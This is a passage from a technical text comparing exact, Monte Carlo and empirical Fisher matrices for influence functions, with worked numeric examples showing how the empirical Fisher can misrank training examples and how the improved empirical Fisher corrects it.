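Take a classifier with two classes and one logit that gives one of the classes a probability of p = 0.99. Its weight in the exact Fisher is p(1 − p) = 0.0099. A single draw returns the likely class 99% of the time, and the squared output-level gradient is then 0.01² = 0.0001. In the other 1% of draws it is 0.99² = 0.9801. The average is correct:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099

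However, no single draw is close to this mean. The standard deviation is (2p − 1)√(p(1 − p)) = 0.0975, about 9.8 times the mean.

Averaging over examples reduces the noise. If 10,000 examples have this prediction and their Jacobians all point in the same direction, the relative standard deviation falls by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to about 0.1. Roughly 100 of the examples will get the unlikely label, and they will contribute 99% of the total.

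If only 100 examples share the direction, there is a 37% chance that none of them gets the unlikely label. The estimated curvature is then 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. With damping of 0.001, the direction's weight in the score is 1/0.0011, or about 909, instead of the correct 1/0.0109, or about 92. Although the MC Fisher is unbiased, its inverse is biased, because the inverse of a noisy positive number is on average larger than the inverse of its mean. Label noise therefore tends to exaggerate influence along directions that few examples share.

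*Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) derives bounds on the variance of two common estimators of the Fisher's diagonal. It finds that the variance depends on how non-linear the network is in each group of parameters, and warns against neglecting this variance. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2026) shows that the relative noise of the MC Fisher can be arbitrarily large. In Sun's example, all of the noise comes from drawing inputs x at random from a distribution with extreme values. The labels add none because the model has one weight close to zero, so it gives both classes a probability of about one half, and the squared gradient is x²/4 whichever label is drawn. A user can avoid this problem by going through every training input once instead of using a random subset.

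Some researchers avoid the noise from sampling labels by using the observed labels instead. *HELENE* (2024), which presents an optimiser for fine-tuning language models, does so because rare tokens seldom turn up in samples. It argues that the result converges to the true diagonal of the Hessian as the batch grows, but this holds only if the observed labels are distributed as the model predicts. Otherwise, using them can introduce an error that more data does not reduce. In the example above, if every observed label is the likely class, the average weight is 0.0001 whether there are ten examples or ten million.

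### When more draws are worth their cost

A second draw for the same input takes two units of compute, because the forward pass is already done, while a fresh input takes three. A fresh input is usually the better choice while unused training inputs remain, because it both reduces label noise and adds a new Jacobian. Extra draws become worthwhile once the user has gone through all the inputs, or when the predictions are so confident that label noise far exceeds the variation between inputs. Halving the label noise takes four draws per input instead of one, which raises the compute per input from three units to nine.

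When there are few classes, a user can instead compute the gradient for every possible label and weight each outer product by the label's probability. This removes the noise from sampling labels. In van de Ven's two-class image tasks, the exact calculation added 345 seconds to training, compared with 190 for one sampled label. Restricting the exact calculation to 500 images added 41 seconds. The final accuracies were 84.9% for the exact version, 84.6% for the 500 images and 83.8% for sampled labels. Van de Ven therefore recommends using fewer examples rather than approximating the expectation over labels.

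This is weak evidence for influence functions. The standard errors were about 0.7 percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance. Elastic weight consolidation also uses only the diagonal of the matrix and never inverts it. In a full matrix for a two-class model, 500 examples can give nonzero curvature in at most 500 directions, and the curvature in every other direction would come from the damping alone.

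Sun's paper also offers a less noisy estimate for the price of one backward pass. It adapts a method by Michael Hutchinson that uses random signs. Instead of drawing one label, the program draws a sign ξ_y, either +1 or −1, for every possible label y. It then runs the backward pass from the vector

s = Σ_y √p_y ξ_y (p − e_y).

The signs ξ_y are independent with mean zero, so products of terms for different labels average to zero. This leaves Σ_y p_y (p − e_y)(p − e_y)^T, which equals diag(p) − pp^T, the exact Fisher's M_n. To compute the estimate in code, one multiplies each label's log-probability by √p_y ξ_y, holding √p_y constant, and differentiates the sum over labels.

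The table compares the two methods for a two-class classifier. The last two columns give the standard deviation for one example as a multiple of the exact weight.

| Probability of the likelier class | Exact weight | One sampled label | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 31.6 | 0.06 |

Random signs are most accurate where the model is most confident, which is where sampled labels are noisiest. Sun adds up the signed terms for a whole batch before taking the outer product. The relative standard deviation of each diagonal entry is then at most √2, but a larger batch does not bring it towards zero. For influence functions, drawing separate signs for each example and forming separate outer products is better. For the 10,000 examples above, this would reduce the relative noise from 0.1 to about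 0.002.

### Products without sampling

An iterative solver can compute the matrix-vector products it needs for the exact Fisher without drawing any labels. Since F is the average of J_n^T M_n J_n, the product with a vector v takes three steps for each example:

1. Compute a = J_n v, the change in the outputs when the parameters move along v. Forward-mode automatic differentiation does this during a forward pass.
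2. Multiply a by M_n. For softmax with cross-entropy, entry k of the result is p_k(a_k − Σ_j p_j a_j).
3. Run a backward pass from the result, which multiplies it by J_n^T.

The second step takes only a few operations per class, even with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, use these Fisher products in the iterative solver LiSSA. They estimate that a Fisher product takes about as long as three evaluations of the model, and a Hessian product about as long as four.

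The solver's main drawback compared with sampling is that it must start again for every query. If it runs for 1,000 iterations with 100 examples in each, one query requires 100,000 example-level products, or 300,000 units of computation. With the same amount of computation, a user could compute pseudo-gradients for 100,000 examples and use the resulting matrix for all queries. But that matrix is useful only in a form that is easy to invert, such as a layer-by-layer factorisation, which introduces its own errors.

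Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches by using an EK-FAC matrix to rescale the solver's steps, which cuts the number of iterations from thousands to hundreds. Errors in the matrix affect how quickly the solver converges but not the answer it converges to.

Sampling-free products are also useful for checking sampling code. The tutorial *Monte-Carlo approximation of the Fisher*, from the software library curvlinops, computes the matrix with and without sampling and shows that the sampled version approaches the GGN as the number of draws grows.

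### Why not enumerate every token?

Enumerating labels also removes the noise from a stored matrix, but the computation grows with the number of classes. Ten classes require ten backward passes per input, or 21 units including the forward pass. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires about 100,000 units for each token it predicts, compared with three for a single draw. A text of 1,000 tokens would need 50 million backward passes.

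Summing over only the most probable tokens can discard most of the curvature. In the example with p = 0.99, the likely label contributes only 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 to the exact weight of 0.0099. Leaving out the unlikely label, which has 1% of the probability, therefore discards 99% of the curvature. For large vocabularies, the practical choices are to draw labels, use random signs, or compute products through the output-level Hessian.

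### Squared error and losses without a likelihood

For squared error, drawing a label means adding Gaussian noise to the prediction. If the loss is c(u − y)², where u is the prediction and y is the label, it equals the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with variance 1/(2c), up to a constant. The noise variance should therefore be 1 for the halved square (c = 1/2) and 1/2 for the unhalved square (c = 1). The average squared gradient with respect to u is then 4c² × 1/(2c) = 2c, which matches the second derivative of the loss.

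Unit variance with an unhalved square gives 4 instead of 2. The main formula of Mlodozeniec and colleagues for diffusion models has this mismatch, while the derivation in their appendix includes the correct factor. The error doubles the matrix before damping, and

(2G + λI)^-1 = ½ (G + (λ/2)I)^-1.

This halves all scores, which leaves their ranking unchanged, but it also halves the effective damping, which can change the ranking. The curvlinops code avoids this by drawing the output-level gradient directly, with mean zero and variance 2c, where c depends on whether the program sums or averages the loss.

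Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the noise η can be any random vector, Gaussian or not, for which the average of ηη^T is the identity matrix. If the network has a single output, η can be a random sign, which gives the exact weight on every draw. The sign can also be dropped in this case, because the example's exact contribution is 2c times the outer product of the output's gradient with itself.

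Some losses, such as the squared hinge loss max(0, 1 − yu)² for output u and labels y = ±1, do not correspond to any likelihood. If this loss were a negative log-likelihood, the sum of exp(−loss) over the two labels would be the same at every u, but it is about 0.74 at u = 0 and 1.02 at u = 1. The loss therefore defines no distribution from which to draw labels, so it has no Fisher matrix to estimate. The GGN still exists because the loss is convex in u. A user can compute it from the output-level Hessian, which here depends on the observed label.

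If a program multiplies the cross-entropy of example n by a weight w_n, that example's pseudo-gradient should have a factor of √w_n instead of w_n, because the outer product squares the factor.

### Averaging gradients before squaring them

Both procedures require a separate gradient for each example, while deep-learning software normally returns the average gradient of a batch. It is tempting to take the outer product of that average, but this gives a different matrix. For a batch of B examples with average gradient ḡ_B,

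B ḡ_B ḡ_B^T = (1/B) Σ_b g_b g_b^T + (1/B) Σ_{a≠b} g_a g_b^T.

The first sum is the intended estimate, and the second contains products of gradients from different examples. *Sophia* (2023), which introduces an optimiser for language models, shows that the second sum averages to zero when the labels are sampled from the model, because the draws are independent and the expected pseudo-gradient at each input is zero. Sophia therefore multiplies the squared batch gradient by B and uses the result as an unbiased estimate of the GGN's diagonal.

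With observed labels, the cross terms need not vanish. If a program draws the batches at random with replacement, the expected result is

F_emp + (B − 1) ḡ ḡ^T,

where ḡ is the average gradient over the training set. F_emp already contains ḡ ḡ^T once, and with B = 128 the batches add it another 127 times. If training stopped early, the matrix then greatly overstates the curvature along ḡ.

Van de Ven reports that two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square the gradient of each batch, computed with the observed labels. This took 58 seconds on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, compared with 100 for computing each example's gradient separately. It reached the same accuracy, but only with a penalty strength λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact Fisher required, so a λ chosen for one implementation may be useless in another.

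Even with sampled labels, squaring a batch gradient is a poor choice for influence functions. Each batch adds only one direction to the matrix, so N examples in batches of size B give a rank of at most N/B instead of N. The estimate is also much noisier. If the 10,000 examples with p = 0.99 form one batch, its relative standard deviation is about 1.4, compared with 0.1 for separate outer products. Sophia reduces this noise by averaging its estimates over many training steps, but an influence calculation usually builds its matrix only once.

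### Sampling tokens in language models

A training example for a language model is usually a text of T tokens, and its loss is the sum of T cross-entropy terms, one for each next-token prediction. There are two ways to sample labels for such a text, and they estimate different matrices.

The Monte Carlo Fisher for influence functions should use the real text as the context. The program runs the text through the model once, draws a token from the predicted distribution at every position, and computes the loss against the drawn tokens. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the program draws "a" in place of "Paris", the prediction for the following token still depends on "Paris". The curvlinops code likewise samples each position independently.

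The alternative is to have the model generate a whole text by feeding each sampled token back into the context. This is slower because the model must generate tokens one at a time. It also changes the inputs, so the resulting Fisher measures how the model's predictions change on texts it generated, whereas the GGN of the training loss measures how they change on the training texts.

Sampling given the real text has the further advantage that one backward pass per text is enough. Let g̃_t be the pseudo-gradient from position t, so that the pseudo-gradient of the whole text is Σ_t g̃_t. Its outer product is

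Σ_t g̃_t g̃_t^T + Σ_{s≠t} g̃_s g̃_t^T.

Given the text, the draws at positions s and t are independent, and each g̃_t averages to zero. The cross-token terms therefore average to zero too:

E[g̃_s g̃_t^T] = E[g̃_s] E[g̃_t]^T = 0.

The remaining sum averages to Σ_t J_t^T (diag(p_t) − p_t p_t^T) J_t, which is the text's contribution to the GGN.

With observed tokens, the cross-token terms need not cancel. Suppose a text has 100 positions, each with two possible tokens, and the model assigns the first token a probability of 0.7 and has the same Jacobian at every position. With sampled tokens, the square of the sum of the 100 output-level gradients averages 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21. If the first token is the observed one at all 100 positions, each gradient is −0.3 and their sum is −30, so the square is 900. The squares of the individual gradients add up to 9, and the cross-token terms account for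 the other 891.

A user of the empirical Fisher must therefore decide whether to treat each text or each token as a training example. Scoring whole texts already requires the gradient of each text, and a matrix built from these gradients includes the cross-token terms. Excluding those terms requires a separate gradient for every token, so the gradients computed for scoring can't be reused to build the matrix.

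Many programs average the loss over the T tokens of a text instead of summing it. The user must then multiply each sampled outer product by T to match the GGN. Without this correction, a text of 1,000 tokens receives only a tenth of its proper weight relative to a text of 100 tokens.

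## When the two matrices agree and when they diverge

The empirical Fisher agrees with the exact Fisher when the training labels look like draws from the model's predictions. Memorised data, wrong labels, a misspecified model and unfinished training can each break this match.

### Two conditions for agreement

Take a group of inputs that share the same Jacobian J, and suppose that a two-class model gives the first class a probability of p on all of them. A share π of these inputs actually have the first class as their label. The squared output-level gradient is (1 − p)² for those examples and p² for the rest, so the average weights on J^T J are

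empirical Fisher: π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π(1 − π) + (p − π)²

exact Fisher: p(1 − p).

The weights are equal when π = p, meaning the observed labels are distributed as the model predicts. The only other solution is p = 1/2, where the squared gradient is 1/4 for either label. Kunstner and colleagues point out that logistic regression with all parameters initialised to zero starts at p = 1/2, so comparing optimisers from that starting point favours the empirical Fisher.

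They also give two conditions under which the labels match the predictions. First, some setting of the model's parameters must give the correct probability of every label at every input. Second, training must have enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to recover those parameters. If both conditions hold, the empirical Fisher at the minimum converges to the exact Fisher as N grows, and both approach the Hessian.

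The first condition applies to the assumed noise as well as to the network, so the mean-estimation example with a variance of 4 instead of 1 fails it. A large network's flexibility makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder, because the network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, including their random part.

### One hundred examples

Suppose that 100 examples share the same features and that the model predicts one class with a probability of 0.99 for each. As in the earlier example with this prediction, each has a weight of 0.0099 in the exact Fisher, which makes 0.99 in total. In the empirical Fisher, an example has a weight of 0.0001 if its label fits the prediction and 0.9801 if its label contradicts it. If one label contradicts the prediction, the total is

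99 × 0.0001 + 0.9801 = 0.99,

the same as for the exact Fisher.

Suppose instead that the network has memorised the exception from some detail of its input, and now assigns probability 0.99 to each of the 100 observed labels. If we still treat the Jacobians as equal, the exact Fisher's total remains 0.99, but the empirical Fisher's falls to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, because almost all of its earlier total came from the one contradicting label.

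Too little data can have the same effect without memorisation. The last column of the table gives the chance of each outcome when every label actually has a 1% chance of contradicting the prediction.

| Contradicting labels | Empirical Fisher, total | Exact Fisher, total | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.99 | 18% |

A Monte Carlo Fisher with one sampled label per input is equally noisy here, but sampling more labels per input reduces the noise. The empirical Fisher is limited to the one label per input in the training set.

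### Why being near a minimum is not enough

Training a model close to convergence does not make its distribution match the data distribution. A common argument for the empirical Fisher assumes that it does, and concludes that the empirical Fisher approaches the exact Fisher once training has nearly converged. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), for example, uses this assumption to derive that the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian. The derivation is correct if the distributions match.

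A two-class model with one logit shows the gap. Let y_n be 1 or 0 and let p_n be the predicted probability of a 1. Then

average gradient = (1/N) Σ_n (p_n − y_n) J_n^T

F_emp − F = (1/N) Σ_n (2p_n − 1)(p_n − y_n) J_n^T J_n.

Both lines are weighted sums of the same prediction errors. The first sum is zero at a minimum of the loss, but the second has different weights, so it can be far from zero there.

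Consider a model with a single parameter θ and logit θx, where half of the inputs have x = 1 and the other half have x = 2. If the true probabilities of label 1 are 0.95 for x = 1 and 0.80 for x = 2, the loss has its minimum at θ = 1.10, where the model predicts 0.75 and 0.90. The errors of −0.20 and +0.10 cancel in the gradient because each is multiplied by x. The exact Fisher, which equals the Hessian here because the logit is linear in θ, is 0.27, but the empirical Fisher is 0.38. If the true probabilities are instead 0.55 and 1.00, the minimum and the exact Fisher stay the same but the empirical Fisher is 0.16, and more data would not remove the gap between the two matrices in either case.

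The two matrices can match for a softmax classifier even when each training input has one fixed label, because they add up examples that share features. In the example with 100 inputs, every label is fixed and every prediction is 0.99, yet the totals match. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) argues that the conditions for agreement cannot hold in practice for such a classifier, because an exact match would require the model to give each input's label a probability of 1, which takes infinitely large weights. This argument is too strong in general, but it does apply to an example whose Jacobian has nothing in common with the others, since no other labels can then balance its own.

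### Memorised and surprising labels

For a single example in a two-class model, the empirical weight is (1 − b)² and the exact weight is b(1 − b), where b is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The ratio of the empirical weight to the exact weight is therefore (1 − b)/b.

| Probability of the observed label | Empirical weight | Exact weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 99 |
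| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

After memorisation, every example is near the bottom of the table. If the model gave every training label the same probability, the empirical Fisher would be too small by a constant factor, but some examples are easier to fit than others. If the model gives easy training labels a probability of 0.999 and hard ones 0.9, the exact Fisher weights a hard example about 90 times as heavily as an easy one, while the empirical Fisher weights it 10,000 times as heavily.

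The top row of the table shows a mislabelled example that the model has not memorised. The model gives its label a probability of 0.01, so the example has a weight of 0.98 in the empirical Fisher and 0.0099 in the exact Fisher. In a two-class model, the exact weight cannot exceed 0.25. In the empirical Fisher, this one example has as much weight as 9,801 examples whose labels the model gives a probability of 0.99.

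Barshan and colleagues found that examples of this kind often have the highest influence scores. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the model gave a mean probability of 0.511 to the training images with the highest ordinary scores, compared with 0.928 for those with the highest relative scores. The empirical Fisher therefore differs most from the exact Fisher for some of the examples that users are most likely to see.

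### Accurate models with the wrong assumptions

High accuracy does not guarantee agreement either. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to three artificial datasets, each with 1,000 points in two equally common classes. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the classes are a linear function of the inputs, which is true for normally distributed classes with the same covariance. On the dataset that met this assumption, the empirical Fisher was close to the exact Fisher at the minimum. In the second dataset, one class had three times the variance of the other, and in the third, the classes were stretched in different directions. On both, the empirical Fisher poorly described the loss around the minimum.

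Yet the misspecified models were more accurate, classifying at least 85% of the points correctly, compared with 73% for the well-specified model. Agreement between the matrices depends on whether a model's probabilities are right, which accuracy doesn't measure because it depends only on which class gets the higher probability.

### A difference of scale or of direction

If the empirical Fisher is c times the exact Fisher F, its inverse is (1/c)F^-1. Every undamped score is then divided by c, so the ranking of training examples doesn't change. The ranking can change if the ratio between the matrices differs across directions in parameter space.

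Kunstner and colleagues also fitted straight lines to artificial data. In one example, the data follow a straight line with a noise variance of 2, but the squared-error loss corresponds to a variance of 1. With enough data, the empirical Fisher is twice the exact Fisher in every direction.

In the other, the noise variance is still 1, but the true relationship is curved: y = x + x²/2 plus noise. The inputs x are drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a line with an intercept and a slope, the exact Fisher is the identity matrix. The best line misses the curve by (x² − 1)/2, so its errors are largest at extreme values of x, where points also have the most effect on the slope. In large samples, the empirical Fisher's diagonal entries are 1.5 for the intercept and 3.5 for the slope.

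Noise that varies across inputs has the same effect, even when the line is correct. If the noise variance were x² instead of 1, the entries would be 1 and 3. The average noise variance would still match the assumed value, so a check of the overall error would not detect the problem.

### Training that stopped early

Early in training, a model's predictions are usually less confident than they will become. Suppose that the model gives one class a probability of 0.7 on a group of inputs with shared features, and that 95% of the labels belong to this class. The exact weight is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. By the formula above, the average empirical weight is

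0.95 × 0.05 + (0.7 − 0.95)² = 0.0475 + 0.0625 = 0.11.

The first part is the variance of the gradients, and the second is the square of their mean, which further training would bring to zero. More than half of the empirical Fisher's weight here comes from the second part and so reflects incomplete training.

The memorised group of 100 examples is an extreme case of this. Its gradients are all identical, so their variance is zero and the empirical Fisher equals the outer product of the mean gradient with itself. The mean is not zero because training could still push the predictions from 0.99 towards 1, unless a penalty such as weight decay prevents this.

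The two matrices can agree even when the mean gradient is large. At p = 1/2 the two weights are equal even if all the labels belong to one class and the mean gradient is as large as it can be at that prediction.

### Gradient covariance and curvature in trained networks

Researchers have compared the two kinds of matrix in real networks, usually to study noise in stochastic gradient descent. Near a minimum, the gradient covariance they measure is nearly the same as the empirical Fisher.

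For squared error, the covariance follows the curvature fairly closely apart from its scale. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, derives that near a minimum with small errors, gradient noise disturbs a model's predictions in proportion to the trace of the Hessian multiplied by the variance of the errors. Because the trace is only the sum of the diagonal entries, this result doesn't establish that the matrices agree in every direction.

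Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient covariance and the Hessian had roughly the same eigenvectors in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Within single fully connected layers, the gradient variance along an eigenvector was proportional to the curvature raised to a power γ. This exponent was close to 1 for squared error but reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy in networks that classified all their training data correctly. With γ = 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has about 630 times the gradient variance, so its ratio of variance to curvature is about 6.3 times as large.

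Zhang and colleagues explain the power law by showing that the covariance depends on the average of the squared per-example Hessians, whereas the Hessian of the loss is the average of the per-example Hessians themselves, so examples with high curvature count more heavily in the covariance. Similarly, in the two-class case, the empirical weight is roughly the square of the exact weight when the label is predicted with near certainty. This would give an exponent of 2 if every direction belonged to examples with equal confidence. For squared error, the exact weight is 1 for every example, so this effect does not occur.

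A high cosine similarity between the diagonals of the two matrices is weaker evidence for the empirical Fisher than it looks. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) compared the diagonals of the gradient covariance and the Fisher halfway through training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found mean cosine similarities between 0.99 and 1.00. But cosine similarity ignores scale and depends mostly on the largest entries. For example, the diagonals (100, 1) and (100, 0.01) have a cosine similarity above 0.9999, although their second entries differ by a factor of 100. An influence score divides by these entries, so it would be very sensitive to that difference.

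*Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compared the eigenvectors of the Hessian with those of the gradient covariance in the attention layers of a small Transformer. The five leading eigenvectors of the two matrices overlapped by 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 means that they span the same space. For eigenvectors 180 to 200, the overlap was only about 0.1. Agreement in the steepest directions is useful to an optimiser, but influence functions give the most weight to flat directions.

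### Calibration in language models

The empirical Fisher is best justified for a language model trained for only one or a few passes over a very large amount of text. In a single pass, the model trains on each text only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise the text's random details. Its predictions on the training text may then be almost as well calibrated as on new text.

There is strong evidence that pretrained language models are well calibrated on new text. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested 45 models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. They fitted corrections that adjusted a model's next-token probabilities without access to the text, then measured the improvement on other passages. The corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. The calibration error could be larger than this, because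 a more flexible correction might have lowered the loss further.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, it could lower its loss by reducing its confidence in those cases. Pretraining directly minimises this loss, so it should make such an easy improvement.

However, these results concern calibration on average, which is not enough for the two matrices to agree. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated on average. Suppose that a model gives a token a probability of 0.9 in two equally common kinds of context, and that the token follows every time in one and 80% of the time in the other. The token follows 90% of the time overall, so the model is calibrated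 on average. If the contexts have separate features, the exact weight is 0.09 in both, but the average empirical weights are 0.01 and 0.17. Their mean is also 0.09, so the matrices have the same total size but weight the directions differently.

Fine-tuning repeatedly on the same examples makes a model unlikely to be calibrated on its training text, even on average. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model Olmo3-7B on written-out reasoning. They kept the number of training steps fixed and varied how often each example was repeated. On a sample of the training data, the model's top prediction was the observed token 75.7% of the time after one epoch, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32, which is the memorised case. The training loss approached zero while the loss on other examples rose.

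A user might well want to study such a model, because repetition also raised its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks from about 17% after one epoch to about 39% after 32. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) likewise finds, across dataset and model sizes, that test accuracy can stay stable while the model's probabilities on test data get much worse.

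Fine-tuning can improve or harm calibration. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict users' likes, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell to 0.0056. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, and Nakkiran and colleagues report that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks calibration.

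Such tests on new questions can't show whether the two matrices agree, because the empirical Fisher uses the training labels. A model that has memorised its training data can be overconfident on new data and underconfident on the training data, where it gives a probability of 0.99 to labels it always gets right. The number of epochs is therefore a more direct warning sign that the matrices may diverge. Kopiczko and colleagues list published recipes that range from two epochs for Olmo 3 to 15 for the reasoning model LIMO. In their own experiments, training-token accuracy was 78.8% after two epochs, which is compatible with good calibration if the model's average confidence was also near 79%. After 16 epochs, close to LIMO's number, accuracy was 98.0%.

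## How the choice changes influence scores

Influence scores divide by curvature, so when the empirical Fisher underestimates the curvature in some direction, that direction contributes too much to the scores. This error can reverse the ranking of the training examples even in a two-parameter regression.

### A regression to check by hand

A model has two parameters, A and B, and 100 training examples. Fifty examples are measurements of A, each with loss (A − x_n)²/2, and the other fifty are measurements of B, each with loss (B − x_n)²/2. At the minimum, each parameter equals the mean of its measurements. Half of the measurements of A lie 0.1 above their mean and half lie 0.1 below it. The measurements of B are split the same way, but at a distance of 1 from their mean. The query is A + B, so its gradient is q = (1, 1).

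Removing one measurement of A shifts the mean of the remaining 49 by 0.1/49, or about 0.002. Removing one measurement of B shifts its mean by 1/49, or about 0.02.

The exact Fisher gives every example a weight of 1, and half of the examples inform each parameter, so both diagonal entries are 0.5. This is also the Hessian. Each example's gradient is its residual, and the predicted shifts are

A: (1/100) × 0.1/0.5 = 0.002

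B: (1/100) × 1/0.5 = 0.02.

The empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared residual. Its entries are 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 for A and 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 for B, which gives

A: (1/100) × 0.1/0.005 = 0.2

B: (1/100) × 1/0.5 = 0.02.

| Effect of removing one example on the query | Measurement of A | Measurement of B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.00204 | 0.0204 |
| Exact Fisher | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.2 | 0.02 |

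The measurements of B are ten times as influential as those of A, but the empirical Fisher estimates that those of A are ten times as influential as those of B. It predicts that deleting a measurement of A would move the mean by 0.2, which is impossible because every measurement of A lies within 0.1 of the old mean. Its prediction for B is right only because those measurements happen to have the variance of 1 that the squared-error loss assumes.

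A Monte Carlo Fisher with one sampled label per input would have entries averaging 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its predictions would typically be off by about 20%, far too little to reverse a tenfold difference. Damping above 0.05 would correct the empirical Fisher's ordering of the two groups.

### Why a better fit raises the score

When all the residuals in a group have the same size r, each gradient is proportional to r and the group's entry in the empirical Fisher is proportional to r², so the score is proportional to r/r² = 1/r. The group's entry in the exact Fisher does not depend on r, so the score computed with it is proportional to r. If the measurements of A were twice as precise, removing one of them would have half the effect, but its empirical Fisher score would double.

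This inversion affects comparisons between directions in parameter space. The scores for two measurements of A with residuals of 0.05 and 0.15 are divided by the same number, so the second score is still three times the first. Influence scores computed with the empirical Fisher can therefore rank similar examples correctly but misrank examples of different kinds.

Classifiers have the same problem, even though the exact Fisher also shrinks as their predictions become confident. Suppose two groups of 50 examples each have their own logit, and the model gives the observed label a probability b of 0.99 throughout one group and 0.7 throughout the other. The exact Fisher predicts that deleting one example changes its group's logit by 1/(50b), which is 0.020 for the confident group and 0.029 for the other. The empirical Fisher predicts a change of 1/(50(1 − b)), which is 2 for the confident group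 and 0.067 for the other. Using the empirical Fisher therefore reverses the ranking and makes the predicted effect 30 times larger for the confident group than for the other.

Kunstner and colleagues describe the same inversion in optimisers. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of the empirical Fisher produces a step whose size is almost inversely proportional to the gradient's. The step can also point in the wrong direction. In a linear regression on the Boston housing data, it sometimes pointed almost opposite to the step computed with the exact Fisher. The training examples' average influence on a query is the dot product of q with such a step, so when the two steps are nearly opposite, the two matrices would give this average opposite signs for most queries.

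### Equal loss reductions and the improved empirical Fisher

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, trace this behaviour to what one optimiser step does to each training example. Collect the training gradients as the rows of an N × D matrix Z, so that the empirical Fisher is Z^T Z/N, and let **1** be a vector of N ones. The sum of the gradients is Z^T **1**. With step size η and damping λ, the optimiser's step is

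d = −η (Z^T Z + λI)^-1 Z^T **1** = −η Z^T (ZZ^T + λI)^-1 **1**.

To first order, the step changes the N losses by

Zd = −η ZZ^T (ZZ^T + λI)^-1 **1** ≈ −η **1**.

The last step holds when λ is small and the gradients are linearly independent. Every example's loss then falls by the same amount η, however well the model already fits that example. Since the change in loss is g_n · d, the update's component along the gradient of example n is −η/‖g_n‖. Wu and colleagues call this the "inversely-scaled projection" issue, because the update moves furthest along the gradients of the examples the model already fits best.

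A straight line fitted to two points illustrates the difference. If the prediction errors are 0.1 and 1, the exact Fisher's step can remove both by changing the predictions by −0.1 and −1. The empirical Fisher's step changes them by −10η and −η, where η is the step size, so the almost correct prediction moves ten times as far as the other.

The result carries over to influence functions because the score is symmetric. The score q^T C^-1 g_n is also the first-order decrease in the loss of example n when the parameters move by −C^-1 q. If the query is the average training loss, the undamped empirical Fisher gives every training example a score of exactly 1, so the scores cannot rank the examples by their influence on that loss.

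The correction by Wu and colleagues aims for a fall in loss proportional to ‖r_n‖², the squared length of the output-level gradient. A Gauss-Newton step produces such a fall if it uses the average of J_n^T J_n as its matrix. To get this behaviour from stored gradients, they divide each gradient by the length of its output-level gradient before taking the outer product:

F_iEF = (1/N) Σ_n g_n g_n^T / ‖r_n‖².

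This method is called the improved empirical Fisher (iEF). It adds almost no overhead, because the backward pass already computes r_n and the program only has to store it. In the two-group regression, dividing by the squared residuals makes both entries 0.5 and restores the correct ranking.

For a model with one output, g_n/|r_n| equals the output's gradient up to sign, so F_iEF is the average of J_n^T J_n. Wu and colleagues prove that this is the exact Fisher for squared error, but it is not exact for classification. In a two-class model with one logit, F_iEF gives every example a weight of 1, while the exact weight is b(1 − b). At b = 0.99, the empirical Fisher underestimates the exact weight by a factor of 99, and F_iEF overestimates it by a factor of 101. For such a model, multiplying each stored outer product g_n g_n^T by b/(1 − b) gives the exact Fisher without sampling any labels.

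With more classes, the improved version still adds only one direction per example, which the observed label determines. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that for most of training, its optimiser steps were closer to the exact Fisher's than those of the empirical Fisher or a one-draw Monte Carlo Fisher. They also propose using it beyond optimisation, for example to prune networks.

They also warn that a Monte Carlo Fisher with one draw per input can suffer from inverse scaling. As a model becomes confident in its training labels, the sampled labels usually match the observed ones, and a matching label produces exactly the training gradient. If every draw matches, the Monte Carlo Fisher equals the empirical Fisher.

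### Scores as a ridge regression

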